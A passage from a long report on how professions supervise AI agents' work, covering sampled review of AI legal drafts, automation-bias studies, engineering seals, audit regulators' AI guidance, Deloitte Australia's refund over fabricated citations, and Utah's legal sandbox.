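Reviewing a random tenth of the work takes a tenth of the time but finds a tenth as many errors, so each error still takes about 24 hours to find. Review may be worth that time for shareholders' agreements, but it is hard to justify for Garfield's £7.50 letter, because ten minutes of a trainee's time at £225 an hour would cost £37.50, five times the price.

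Choosing tasks by risk improves the result, as the third row shows. Patron recommends sorting AI-assisted work by the consequences of an error, with light review for a covering letter and close testing for a research note that decides whether a client sues. But risk-based selection leaves the remaining 90% unchecked, and the firm cannot know how many errors it contains. The firm also needs a smaller random sample, which is why the SRA wants supervisors to see work that nobody referred to them.

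If lawyers check 400 random tasks and find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 0.75%, which would still allow 30 errors in 4,000 tasks. If the lawyers miss 30% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.1%, which is above the 1% rate in the example. At that 1% rate, these lawyers would find no errors in about one sample in 17. To rule out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the firm would need roughly 3,000 checks that find no errors, or 4,300 if the lawyers miss 30% of errors.

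Sampling is much better at finding a fault that an agent repeats. Suppose a bad update puts the same wrong clause into 100 of the 4,000 documents. A random sample of 400 would contain about ten of them, and reviewers with a 70% chance of noticing each one would almost certainly notice at least one. The firm could then search its records and correct all 100, which it could not easily do with 100 unrelated human mistakes. But this calculation assumes that each reading is an independent chance to notice the fault. If the clause is wrong because the law has changed, and the reviewers don't know about the change, all ten documents will look correct to them.

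Checks on finished work therefore can't replace control over the agents. In Legal Futures' *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), law graduate Eleonora Dimitrova calls output checking "not a primary control". She expects the SRA to ask firms why they chose a system and what risks they identified beforehand. The guidance supports her emphasis on preparation but also requires supervisors to assess the accuracy of the work they check. Firms need both preparation and output checks, because tests before launch cannot anticipate every change in the law or every client's facts.

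### Experiments on human checking

The 70% detection rate in the example is an assumption. Most of the evidence on how well people catch AI errors comes from doctors and students rather than practising lawyers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the doctors who saw only correct recommendations.

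The trial shows that training did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. It does not measure how often doctors catch errors, because the comparison group had correct advice. Part of the gap between the groups may come from lacking that help rather than from believing the errors. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with a general reasoning model, with a legal research tool or without AI. The reasoning model deepened the students' analysis, but some of the material it invented remained in their finished work. Students who used the research tool, which draws its answers from legal sources, submitted about as much invented material as students without AI. In this experiment, a better tool prevented the kind of errors that students with the general model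 had failed to catch. Both this trial and the Pakistani one used models that have since been surpassed, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. Their findings on how people respond to errors are more likely to last.

Better agents could make reviewers less attentive. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in only 1%. Reading a contract is not the same as searching an image, but both require someone to keep looking after a long run of finding nothing. If the effect carries over, a reviewer who catches 90% of the errors in a poor agent's drafts may catch a much smaller share of those in a good agent's drafts, so the detection rate d would fall along with the error rate p.

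Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Dhein accepts a version of this concern for lawyers, and would let juniors summarise documents with AI but have them learn legal research by hand, so that they can later find the mistakes in AI research.

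A lawyer reviewing an agent's draft may spot omissions more easily with a second draft to compare it with. In a small test for the Channel 4 programme *Dispatches*, Garfield and a trainee solicitor, Charlotte Jaques, each prepared a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. Jaques took four hours and cost £1,080 including VAT, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. Jaques's supervisor compared the drafts without knowing who had written which. She preferred Jaques's because it contained more information, and thought a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. One claim can't establish which is better in general, but having both drafts made the omissions easier for the supervisor to see.

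### The claim that human checking adds risk

Young's plan to move from checking everything to checking samples depends partly on software that can assess its own accuracy. He told Law360 that, with enough data, the technology should be able to do this reliably and flag work for human review only when something looks doubtful. By April 2026 he had gone further, telling Thomas that human checking might soon be more of a risk than a benefit.

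This is possible, since a reviewer can spoil correct work by misreading a date, replacing a sound clause with one they habitually use, or making a typing error. In the example, reviewing all 4,000 tasks removes 28 errors. If reviewers also damaged 1% of the correct documents, they would add about 40 errors and leave clients worse off than with no review. Review adds more errors than it removes if reviewers spoil more than about one correct document in 140. If the agents' error rate fell to 0.1%, that threshold would be about one in 1,400, so the claim becomes more plausible as agents improve.

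*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Adding people usually lowered performance when the AI was better than they were, but the combination tended to beat both when the people were better.

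The finding supports removing human review only where the agent is better than the lawyer at the task, and Garfield has published no measurement showing this. Young observes that the checking lawyer rarely has to change anything, but that could mean either that the system is excellent or that the lawyer is inattentive.

Errors also differ in importance. A reviewer who adds three typos but removes a claim against the wrong company has increased the number of errors and still helped the client. A comparison should therefore weigh each error by the harm it could do, and lawyers may be most useful on the rare serious ones. Young expects defended claims to need the most checking time.

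Software that checks itself would not solve the problem alone either. A language model that misreads an invoice may misread it again when it reviews its own draft. Ordinary code that compares the sum claimed with the client's accounting records is more independent, but it catches only the mistakes its programmers anticipated. Julie Bishop, director of the Law Centres Network, compared Garfield's platform with a supermarket self-checkout, which is useful as long as someone is nearby to help.

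Vos's lecture suggests that human checking may weaken even where the rules still require it. He predicts that a judge given 1,000 machine-recommended decisions will end up approving them because time and money are short. Law firms face the same pressure. The law firm Beale & Co warns that clients soon expect the speed AI makes possible as a minimum, while the consequences of errors come later. Some industries are already looking to have people review only the anomalies. A firm that did this openly, with a tested system and checks on a random sample, might protect clients better than one that promised a solicitor's approval but allowed two minutes for it.

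Firms could test Young's claim. Conclusive Legal tested its AI on planted issues, and a firm could similarly test its lawyers by adding known errors to the drafts they review. It would then remove any that remained before the drafts went out. If the lawyers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate would be about 70%, with a margin of error from 56% to 81%. The firm could also count how often they made a correct draft worse. With both figures and the agents' error rate, it could show the SRA whether its review protects clients.

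## Audit and engineering: signing for work done by AI

Engineers and auditors sign off on finished work more formally than most lawyers do. A named professional signs the drawing or the audit report and answers for all of it, including the parts other people produced. A city official can therefore approve a building, and an investor can rely on a company's accounts, without knowing who did the calculations.

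An engineer who signs a design vouches, among other things, that they controlled the design work, while an audit partner who signs an opinion vouches that the team gathered enough evidence to support it. Auditors can therefore hand more of the work to AI agents than engineers can.

### Responsible charge

American engineers sign a drawing by applying a seal with their name and licence number. They may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge". Under North Carolina's rule, as summarised in the state transport department's ethics training (NCDOT, 2026), the engineer must have direct control and full professional knowledge of the work. The engineer must also have authority to review, change or reject it throughout its development, as well as at the end.

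The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a voluntary body, defines responsible charge as being "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Other people may make decisions under the engineer's supervision, but reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in their development does not count as responsible charge.

An engineer who seals work they did not direct therefore commits an offence even if the drawing is perfect, because the seal falsely certifies that they controlled the design. The rule also helps prevent errors that a later review can miss. Suppose the bakery owner wants a raised floor to store flour, and an agent designs it to carry 50 pounds per square foot, which is normal for an office. Even light storage needs about 125. A reviewer who checks the beams against the load stated on the drawing will find that they pass, whereas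 an engineer who had directed the design from the start would have asked what the floor was for.

State boards do punish licence holders who seal work they did not supervise, though penalties vary. *Case Study*, by the training provider PDH-Pro, describes a North Carolina reprimand and $5,000 fine for several violations, including sealing work not done under responsible charge. Oregon permanently revoked a licence because its holder failed to supervise the preparation of certified plans, concealed earlier discipline and ignored the board. Neither case involved AI, and no state board appears to have published a decision on a sealed design produced by AI.

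### The case of Engineer A

The closest thing to a ruling is an advisory opinion from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which cannot suspend a licence. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", whose mentor had recently retired. Engineer A used unfamiliar AI software to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant, and then to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the client's site.

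Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles. The board accepted that the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. The board still found fault with it because Engineer A had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and had not cited technical sources.

Engineer A only skimmed the plans. The client found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations were missing. The board concluded that Engineer A had not maintained responsible charge and had acted unethically in sealing the plans. It compared AI with an engineering intern. The engineer must set the guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result.

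The board was less clear about whether engineers must tell clients they used AI. In its discussion, it found that AI had shaped the work enough to warrant disclosure, but it formally concluded that engineers have no ethical duty to disclose unless their contract requires it.

The board's view of the report is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition, since Engineer A reviewed most of the text after the software had written it. The board most likely treated the report differently from the design because a reader can check a report's facts against published sources, while a finished drawing may not show the choices behind it.

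Under NSPE's definition of responsible charge, a firm could not let AI agents design a floor overnight and have an engineer seal it after a careful read in the morning. It might comply if the engineer set the loads, chose between the agents' options and approved each stage. English solicitors have more freedom because the Mazur judgment allows them to check only a sample of routine work.

The engineering rule could rule out a safer method. An independent engineer who recalculated every beam from scratch might catch more errors than one who had steered the design and shared its assumptions. Under NSPE's definition, the independent engineer still could not seal the design. This objection will be stronger if firms show through testing that designs produced by AI agents and independently recalculated contain fewer serious errors than those of ordinary design teams.

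### The engagement partner and the working papers

Each audit has an engagement partner, the licensed auditor who leads it. In the UK, this partner signs the audit report in their own name on the firm's behalf. In the United States, the firm signs and must report the partner's name to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of listed companies.

Under the international standard that the UK has adopted, the partner takes overall responsibility for the quality of the audit. The partner must be involved enough throughout to determine whether the team's significant judgements and conclusions are sound, but need not read every working paper. Large audits can involve hundreds of people, so partners have long signed for work they did not see.

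The working papers must let an experienced auditor who had no part in the audit understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and how it reached its conclusions. American rules also require them to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. A firm can record that an AI agent did the work, but an inspector cannot interview the agent as they could a junior auditor.

### The British and American regulators

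The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates audits of major UK companies, issued guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first on these technologies from any audit regulator. *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, notes that the accountability of firms and of the individuals who sign audits "remains unchanged".

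The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers errors in an AI tool's output, auditors who misuse sound output, and audit methods that breach the standards even when the tool works. Firms can reduce errors through careful design, testing before release, staff training and human review. If a tool performs consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it, less review may be enough.

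The FRC illustrates this with two imaginary tools. One summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor must still read the minutes. The other examines every customer contract for signs that the company recorded revenue wrongly. A language model extracts risk indicators, such as refund terms, and ordinary code combines them into a score. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold, but nobody routinely checks how the tool classified each contract.

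The solicitors' regulator has published no comparable example of AI work that goes ahead without item-by-item review. The FRC's example is defensible because auditors have always tested only a sample of contracts, and the tool may choose a better one. But the tool flags work for a human only when the model is uncertain, so confident mistakes are not flagged. The auditor is supposed to watch for signs that the unselected contracts are riskier than expected.

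In November 2026, the FRC also issued guidance on how audit firms can stay independent when they use technology, including AI (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

The PCAOB has been more cautious. In July 2024 PCAOB staff described limited conversations with firms about generative AI and a research project on whether auditors needed new guidance or standards. CalCPA, the Californian accountants' society, notes that the changes on technology-assisted analysis that the board adopted in June 2024 do not specifically cover AI. It says there is no formal safe harbour, so firms assume that existing standards permit AI if they validate it properly. Remarks published by PCAOB (2025) called for clear guidance so that the board would not discourage useful technology. In December 2025 its acting chair, George Botic, warned against overreliance on AI, according to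 King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

Jim Logothetis, the current PCAOB chairman, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*). The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, warns in a practice aid that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen controls, supervision and scepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

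Neither regulator appears to have blamed AI for a deficient audit in a published inspection finding, but this is weak evidence that the tools are safe. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that the six largest UK firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, points out that inspections run about a year behind and that firms first used generative AI mostly for office tasks. It also says the FRC plans to review generative AI at the eight largest firms.

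More general findings on audit quality offer little help. The FRC (2026) reported in July that audit quality was improving but inconsistent, and that a gap persisted between the largest and smallest firms, particularly in their quality management systems. Smaller firms are therefore likely to find it harder to test AI tools properly.

### Deloitte Australia's refund

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for jobseekers, for about A$440,000 according to CFO Dive. After Deloitte delivered its report in July 2025, the academic Chris Rudge found that it cited nonexistent research. The report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025).

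The department's letters, in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, show how the dispute developed. The report attributed two non-existent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and complete citations. Deloitte told the finance department that these uses had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling the department that AI was the cause.

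The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. It argued that the payment depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte corrected the citations and the case summary, said the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected, and repaid the money.

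Advisory work like this needs no audit licence, so the client's main remedy was under its contract. Individual accountants might still answer to a professional body they had joined, but Deloitte did not need a regulator's permission to keep selling such reports.

A licensed auditor who made similar mistakes in an audit would have faced an inspector with access to the working papers, even if the client was satisfied. An invented source in those papers counts as missing evidence, and regulators can discipline an auditor for insufficient evidence even when the company's accounts are right. Deloitte's assurance that its conclusions still stood would therefore not have been a full defence. A wrong footnote with no bearing on the audit opinion would probably lead only to criticism in an inspection report.

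Australia's auditor disciplinary board can suspend or cancel an auditor's registration for serious failures. The FRC can fine both the firm and the partner and exclude the partner from the profession. Clyde & Co's *Financial Reporting Council Annual Enforcement Review 2026* (2026) reports that the FRC now routinely obtains Teams and WhatsApp messages in its investigations and that the FRC's latest enforcement review includes a warning about AI. Insufficient evidence and lack of scepticism are among the failings the FRC finds most often.

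The PCAOB can fine auditors, bar them and revoke a firm's registration. It recently created five specialist enforcement units, according to Prickett (2026), in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, fined the audit firm BF Borgers $12 million and its owner $2 million, and permanently barred both from practising before it. The commission found that staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded reviews that never happened.

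### Signing for work that nobody can reconstruct

Suppose an audit firm uses the FRC's imaginary contract tool on a company with 2,000 contracts, and the tool selects 80 for testing. One of the other 1,920 promises customers a "goodwill credit" on request, which works like a refund. The model does not classify the credit as a refund, so the contract scores low and nobody reads it. The company overstates its revenue, and two years later an investigator asks the engagement partner what went wrong.

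A junior auditor who missed a clause could at least try to explain why, but when an AI tool misses one, the partner may be unable to reconstruct what the tool did. The supplier may have withdrawn the model. Even if the model is still available, it can answer the same prompt differently or give an unreliable explanation of its earlier answer.

Under the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), a tool is explainable if people can understand its behaviour well enough for the task. The FRC does not require auditors to understand a model's inner workings, and an approximate explanation may be enough. In its example, a tool flags accounting entries because their values are unusual for their descriptions. The auditors find that the values are correct and the descriptions wrong, so they also check similar entries the tool did not flag, which may be the risky ones. They can do this only because the tool shows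 why it flagged each entry.

The investigator in the contract example would need records that the firm made at the time:

| Investigator's question | Record needed | What the FRC suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Which system did the work? | Version of the tool and model | On the audit file, or held centrally if controls allow only the approved version |
| What did the auditors give it? | Prompts, settings and data | On the audit file |
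| Why did the firm trust it? | Test results and approval for this use | Mostly held centrally |
| Why did it select these 80 contracts? | Risk indicators for each one | On the audit file |
| Why did it pass over the other 1,920? | Extracts and scores for each one | Not listed for the audit file |
| What did it refer to a person? | Each question and the auditor's answer | Not listed for the audit file |

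The FRC's guidance is not prescriptive and warns that excessive documentation takes time away from better audit work. But software can save the missing records automatically, and the most important ones for this investigator concern contracts nobody read. American firms must keep audit papers for seven years and may not be able to run the same model again in that time, so they should save the original outputs.

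With these records, a partner can still honestly sign an audit, because they can confirm that the firm tested the tool for this purpose, that the team used it properly, and that the results fit what they know about the company. If the tool then misses the goodwill credit, the partner may have done nothing wrong, and more of the responsibility falls on the firm that approved the tool.

The PCAOB is already moving in that direction. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis said inspections would focus mainly on firms' quality-control systems and use individual audits to test them. He also said responsibility at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had become too widely spread for the firm to enforce its standards. The board's new quality-control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB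 shares Q&A on QC 1000*). The version adopted in 2024 makes the firm's chief executive ultimately responsible for its quality-control system, so a named person answers for the system as well as for each audit.

Better records would not help an engineer who seals a drawing of a floor that AI agents designed overnight. A complete log would show that no engineer had directed the work, which makes sealing the drawing an offence.

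## Utah's legal sandbox: what it tested and what it found

There is little evidence of how well AI does legal work without a licence holder directing it, because American rules mostly forbid this arrangement. In August 2020 Utah's Supreme Court opened the first legal regulatory sandbox in the United States, which could have produced such evidence. The court lifted certain rules for chosen firms and monitored the results. Non-lawyers could own these firms, and non-lawyers or software could provide the legal services.

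By January 2024 the sandbox firms had delivered 76,216 services, and the regulator had received 14 complaints. Supporters of reform cite this record as a sign that looser rules are safe. The record provides some evidence about outside ownership and about non-lawyers who work with a lawyer, but almost none about AI working alone, because the only firm authorised to operate with little or no lawyer involvement never opened.

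### How the scheme works

The Utah Supreme Court wanted a "high-quality, innovative, affordable, and competitive market" for legal services. It first planned a two-year pilot, then extended it to seven years in May 2021 to allow time for effects to show. Under the order that created the pilot, it expires seven years after 14 August 2020 unless the court expressly authorises it to continue.

A small Innovation Office runs the sandbox day to day. The office is housed within the Utah State Bar, according to the bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*. A volunteer committee meets monthly to review applications and recommend which firms to admit, and the court decides.

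The office sorts firms into three levels by how far they depart from ordinary practice. Low-innovation firms are mostly conventional practices with unusual owners. Moderate-innovation firms use non-lawyers or software to provide services, with some lawyer involvement. High-innovation firms have minimal or no lawyer involvement, so an AI agent that advised clients by itself would fall into this level.

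Once a firm opens, it must regularly report how many services it has delivered, in which areas of law, and by what kind of provider. Clients can complain directly to the office, which looks for three kinds of harm: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise a legal right, and buying an unnecessary or unsuitable service. The office can also audit the quality of the work at moderate- and high-innovation firms.

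Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) note that Utah, unlike Arizona, has never required each sandbox firm to have a compliance lawyer. In 2022, non-lawyers who owned, managed or worked for a sandbox firm were exempt from the state's conduct rules, so the main penalty was to suspend or end the firm's authorisation. That is closer to how the SRA treats English firms than to the usual American system.

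### The evaluation and its arithmetic

IAALS, the legal reform institute in Denver, is evaluating the sandbox independently of the court, but it has a stake in the idea because Utah based the sandbox largely on a model that IAALS published in 2019. Cornett and Bednarz present their November 2025 findings as a snapshot to help improve the sandbox before a final assessment.

The researchers extracted up to 45 figures from each of the 38 monthly reports that the office published over 41 months. In July 2023 they surveyed 90 firms, including some that the court had rejected or that had withdrawn, and 35 replied. They also interviewed six people involved in designing or running the sandbox, and read court orders, manuals and letters. They did not survey clients or have lawyers re-examine a sample of the work, so their evidence on quality comes from the office's complaint counts and audits.

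Demand to join the sandbox was strong at first. The office had received 31 applications by October 2020 and 105 by February 2023, when it stopped accepting more. By January 2024 the court had authorised 51 firms, 37 of them low-innovation and 14 moderate-innovation, and 33 firms had filed data on their services. Moderate-innovation firms provided 43,900 of the 76,216 services reported, or 58%.

Several of the published figures do not agree with one another:

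| Measure | Published figure | Recalculated from the published counts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of all complaints (14) | 1 in 4,011 services | 1 in 5,444 |
| Rate of complaints about harm (9) | 1 in 8,468 services | 1 in 8,468 |
| Share of services that led to a complaint | Less than 0.01% | 0.018% |
| Services by type of provider, January 2024 | 76,216 in total | 60,284 + 13,932 = 74,216 |
| Services by innovation level, July 2023 | 60,798 in total | 29,449 + 34,123 = 63,572 |

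A rate of 1 in 4,011 would require 19 complaints. Cornett and Bednarz took this rate and the harm rate directly from the office's January 2024 report, so the mistake may have started there. Neither version of the overall rate is below 0.01%, which would require seven complaints or fewer. The nine complaints about harm alone come to 0.012%.

The 2,000 services missing from the provider figures appear to result from a single wrong digit, since the two categories add up correctly in the other months shown. Depending on which number is wrong, lawyers and their staff account for between 79% and 82% of services. These errors don't change the evaluation's general conclusion that lawyers delivered about four-fifths of services and few clients complained, but the complaint rate isn't precise enough to quote to four digits.

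*A Better Way to Regulate*, from the American think tank Pioneer Institute, gives a different rate of roughly one complaint for every 2,123 services and calls this "on par or better than traditional lawyers". At that rate, 76,216 services would have produced about 36 complaints. The comparison with lawyers has no visible basis either. IAALS says that nobody systematically tracks equivalent data on ordinary legal services, and the court's own advisers agree.

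### What 14 complaints can show

Clients often can't judge legal work, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss many errors. Mistakes in wills surface especially late, and wills and other end-of-life planning were the largest category of sandbox work in 15 of the first 18 months with data.

If 1% of the 76,216 services contained a serious error, there would be 762 errors, and the 14 complaints would mean that about one affected client in 54 complained to the office. If half the affected clients complained, there would be only 28 errors, or about one in 2,700 services. The complaint count is consistent with either case.

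Audits can find poor work even when the client is satisfied, because an auditor reads the work itself. The office carried out three, all at moderate-innovation firms. The auditors found no material or substantial harm and rated the services at least satisfactory. These audits are the best evidence of quality that the sandbox produced, but three are too few to support a general conclusion about 51 firms.

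The reports also don't show how much of the work software did. Firms put each service into one of two categories. The first covers work by a lawyer, a lawyer's employee, or software that completes forms with a lawyer involved. The second covers work by a non-lawyer, human or software, again with a lawyer involved. Software can appear in either category, so a regulator could not use these figures to compare its error rate with a paralegal's. Every firm that opened had some lawyer involvement, so there was no data on services without it.

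It is also unclear how far the sandbox reached the people it was meant to help. Business law stayed among the three largest areas throughout, while housing dropped out of the published rankings in September 2022 and had not returned by January 2024. The rankings listed at most seven areas, so some housing work may have continued. Firms told IAALS that they were reaching communities in need, and the people running the sandbox agreed, but neither group is neutral.

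Cornett and Bednarz estimated the value of the scheme's benefits in the fourth part of the evaluation, published in May 2026. They divided the estimated value of its outcomes by the estimated value of its inputs, which included money and the time of judges, court staff and participants. For outcomes with no market price, they used stand-ins such as published salaries and average service costs. They concluded that the first three years produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value for each dollar invested.

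That return is modest and very uncertain. It disappears if the benefits are overstated by 15% in the lower estimate or by about 41% in the higher one. The hardest part is deciding what would have happened without the sandbox, since a client who would otherwise have gone to an ordinary lawyer gains less than one who would have had no help. Cornett and Bednarz acknowledge that social outcomes rarely have a single cause. They also left out benefits that might take longer to appear, such as lasting changes in how firms deliver services, so the true return could be higher.

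Nick Stiles, who administers Utah's appellate courts, gave one reason for the thin evidence when IAALS announced the fourth report. He said the court collects data to regulate firms rather than to study access to justice. Regulators need to know whether to intervene at a particular firm, but the monthly reports were not designed to show how clients would have fared elsewhere, which researchers need to know.

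### The firm that never opened

One high-innovation firm appears in the authorisation figures from at least July 2021 until February 2023. It had withdrawn by January 2024 without serving anyone. The published material doesn't name it or explain its withdrawal.

Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) includes a February interim report to the court, which states that no lawyer-free models were approved. Six months later, a draft from the same project said that the court had authorised one high-innovation firm. Both can be true, because the draft defines high-innovation firms as having "minimal or no" lawyer involvement, so this firm may have planned to keep a lawyer in a small role. Either way, no service was observed running without a lawyer in the sandbox.

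The other technology firms kept lawyers involved. The Utah Supreme Court's working group on AI and legal technology counted three moderate-innovation firms that used software to deliver services: 1Law, which handles injury claims and other matters; Superlegal, also known as Lawgeex, which reviews contracts; and Rasa Legal, which helps people clear criminal records. Rasa has since left the sandbox voluntarily.

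### Why AI companies stayed away

In its draft of 26 August 2026, the working group concludes that the sandbox was ahead of its time. When it opened, no commercially significant language model was available to the public, and the software the court had in mind mostly assembled documents from templates. In the group's view, AI became minimally capable of complex legal tasks only in 2025. By then, consumers were getting legal help directly from general chatbots, whose makers had not asked any legal regulator for permission.

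Timing explains the early years better than the later ones. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the office was closed to new applications from about February 2023 until at least January 2024. The sandbox therefore could not have admitted a legal service built on a language model for at least the first year in which a start-up could easily have built one. In September 2024 the court told the office to resume the activities it had paused.

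The rules also kept changing. In March 2023 the court narrowed the scheme to firms whose services would help close the access-to-justice gap, and reorganised how it was run. ABA Journal's *Nearly 30 legal entities may leave Utah's regulatory sandbox program* reported that at least 27 participants might leave because the new rules required them to show that they would reach underserved Utah consumers. The court had good reason for the change, as its reform committee later found that some out-of-state firms had used the relaxed rules to market themselves without clearly benefiting Utahns. But the change made the sandbox less attractive to investors, according to the working group, and an AI company planning a national product would first have had to show a specific benefit to Utah.

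National companies had little to gain from Utah's sandbox, because a permit there covered only about 1% of the country's population and the same service might be unauthorised practice in other states. Some firms told the people running the sandbox that they had stayed out for this reason. The Utah Supreme Court's *Joint Workgroup Meeting* (2025) records Andrea Donahue, who directs the Innovation Office, giving the committee the 1% figure and saying that even seven years is too short to gather data and develop an alternative legal market. She also said that the sandbox had not been designed around AI.

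Permission to operate was uncertain even in Utah. Firms that replied to the IAALS survey complained of long delays, unclear reporting requirements and the lack of a settled route from the pilot to a permanent licence. A company that relied on disclaimers instead could start immediately and operate nationally. SixFifty, a legal software company, applied to the sandbox early but ended up operating entirely outside it.

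The biggest problem for any voluntary sandbox is that companies can choose to stay out. They will accept vetting and reporting only if entry protects them from a risk they take seriously, and American states rarely prosecute unauthorised practice of law. A sandbox can still help cautious organisations such as legal aid groups. It is much less likely to attract the makers of the general chatbots that most people use, even though those companies could give a regulator the most information.

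Staffing was the other weakness. Two full-time employees ran the office for most of its life, and the volunteers who vetted applications brought whatever expertise they had. The process included no technology experts or data consultants. Vetting a will-writing firm mainly requires legal knowledge, but vetting an AI agent means testing it on many cases, finding out what changes when its developer updates it, and deciding what the developer must report. The office probably could not have assessed an autonomous legal agent if a company had applied with one in 2025.

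### The working group's advice and the court's decision

The working group recommends that any other state planning a sandbox work with academics to design its data system before opening, hire more than two people, and be able to bring in legal and technical experts for particular applications. These measures cost money, and the February interim report warned that vetting and audits are labour-intensive and hard to scale.

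The group advises Utah not to keep the sandbox open just to wait for an autonomous legal service. It thinks such a service may appear and seek a licence in the foreseeable future, and that Utah could be an early state to grant one. If that happens, the court could work with the state's separate AI office, which has technical staff. For legal AI already in use, the group prefers its proposed exception for tools that display three disclaimers.

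Under that proposal, Utah would learn less about legal AI than the sandbox was designed to show. The exception requires notices to users but no registration, reports to the court or audits. The interim report cautioned against relying only on consumer complaints and lawsuits, but the August draft leaves little other oversight once a tool displays its notices. The group can reasonably reply that AI companies never entered the sandbox, so its reporting rules produced no information about them, and that a burdensome scheme would deter them again. A lighter requirement might avoid this objection, such as a short annual report from each provider with the number of Utah users, known serious errors and corrections.

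The wider committee planned to give the court its final recommendations in the summer or autumn of 2026. By early December the court did not appear to have announced a decision on the sandbox's future or adopted the AI exception. It has until August 2027 to decide. IAALS intends to publish its final evaluation only after the pilot ends, so the court may have to decide without the full results whether to extend the scheme or let it lapse.

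The court must also decide what happens to existing clients and firms. Some sandbox programmes train social workers and other non-lawyers to give free advice on matters such as housing and debt, and the committee is designing a permanent licence for them. In February, two firms, Elysium Legal and Rasa Legal, still did not fit any of the committee's proposed categories.

### Canada's sandboxes and the UK's AI Growth Lab

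Several of the provincial law societies that regulate Canadian lawyers opened sandboxes soon after Utah did. The Law Society of British Columbia announced one in December 2020. It gives each approved provider a letter promising not to act against the provider for unauthorised practice as long as the provider keeps to agreed conditions. Colorado's similar policy for technology platforms covers any provider that meets its conditions, whereas British Columbia assesses each proposal first. Alberta's law society also has a sandbox.

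Ontario's Access to Innovation scheme comes closest to the test that Utah did not carry out. The Law Society of Ontario approved it in 2021 as a five-year pilot limited to technology-based legal services, so unlike Utah's sandbox, it did not also have to cover new forms of ownership. Ontario has nearly 40% of Canada's population, so approval there is much more valuable to a company than approval in Utah. Even so, the scheme seems to have admitted few providers. No Canadian law society appears to have published an evaluation as detailed as Utah's, so the Canadian schemes offer alternative designs but little evidence about error rates or harm.

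The British government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025. Companies would test AI products under real conditions in sectors including healthcare and professional services, while regulators temporarily relaxed or changed particular rules. The SRA joined in June 2026, and six months is too short for the lab to have produced results for legal services to compare with Utah's.

Utah's sandbox let non-lawyers own law firms and provide legal services. That would change little in England and Wales, where non-lawyers may already own law firms and anyone may give most kinds of legal advice. Supervision rules are what limit AI-run firms there, because the Solicitors Regulation Authority has not settled whether a solicitor may check only a sample of an AI agent's work.

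A sandbox could test how many errors reach clients when a solicitor checks only a sample of the work done by AI agents. An authorised firm might let its agents send routine debt letters after a solicitor had checked one in ten, while a second solicitor, working for the lab, read every letter and recorded the errors. The SRA would learn the result without waiting for complaints. If the results were poor, the firm could correct the letters and return to full checking.

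The number of cases would limit what such a trial could prove. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks, roughly five times the number of claims that Garfield.Law's clients started in its first year or so. The SRA would probably have to pool results from several firms or run the trial for years. Each time the agents were updated during the trial, the earlier results might no longer apply.

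## Medicine: AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

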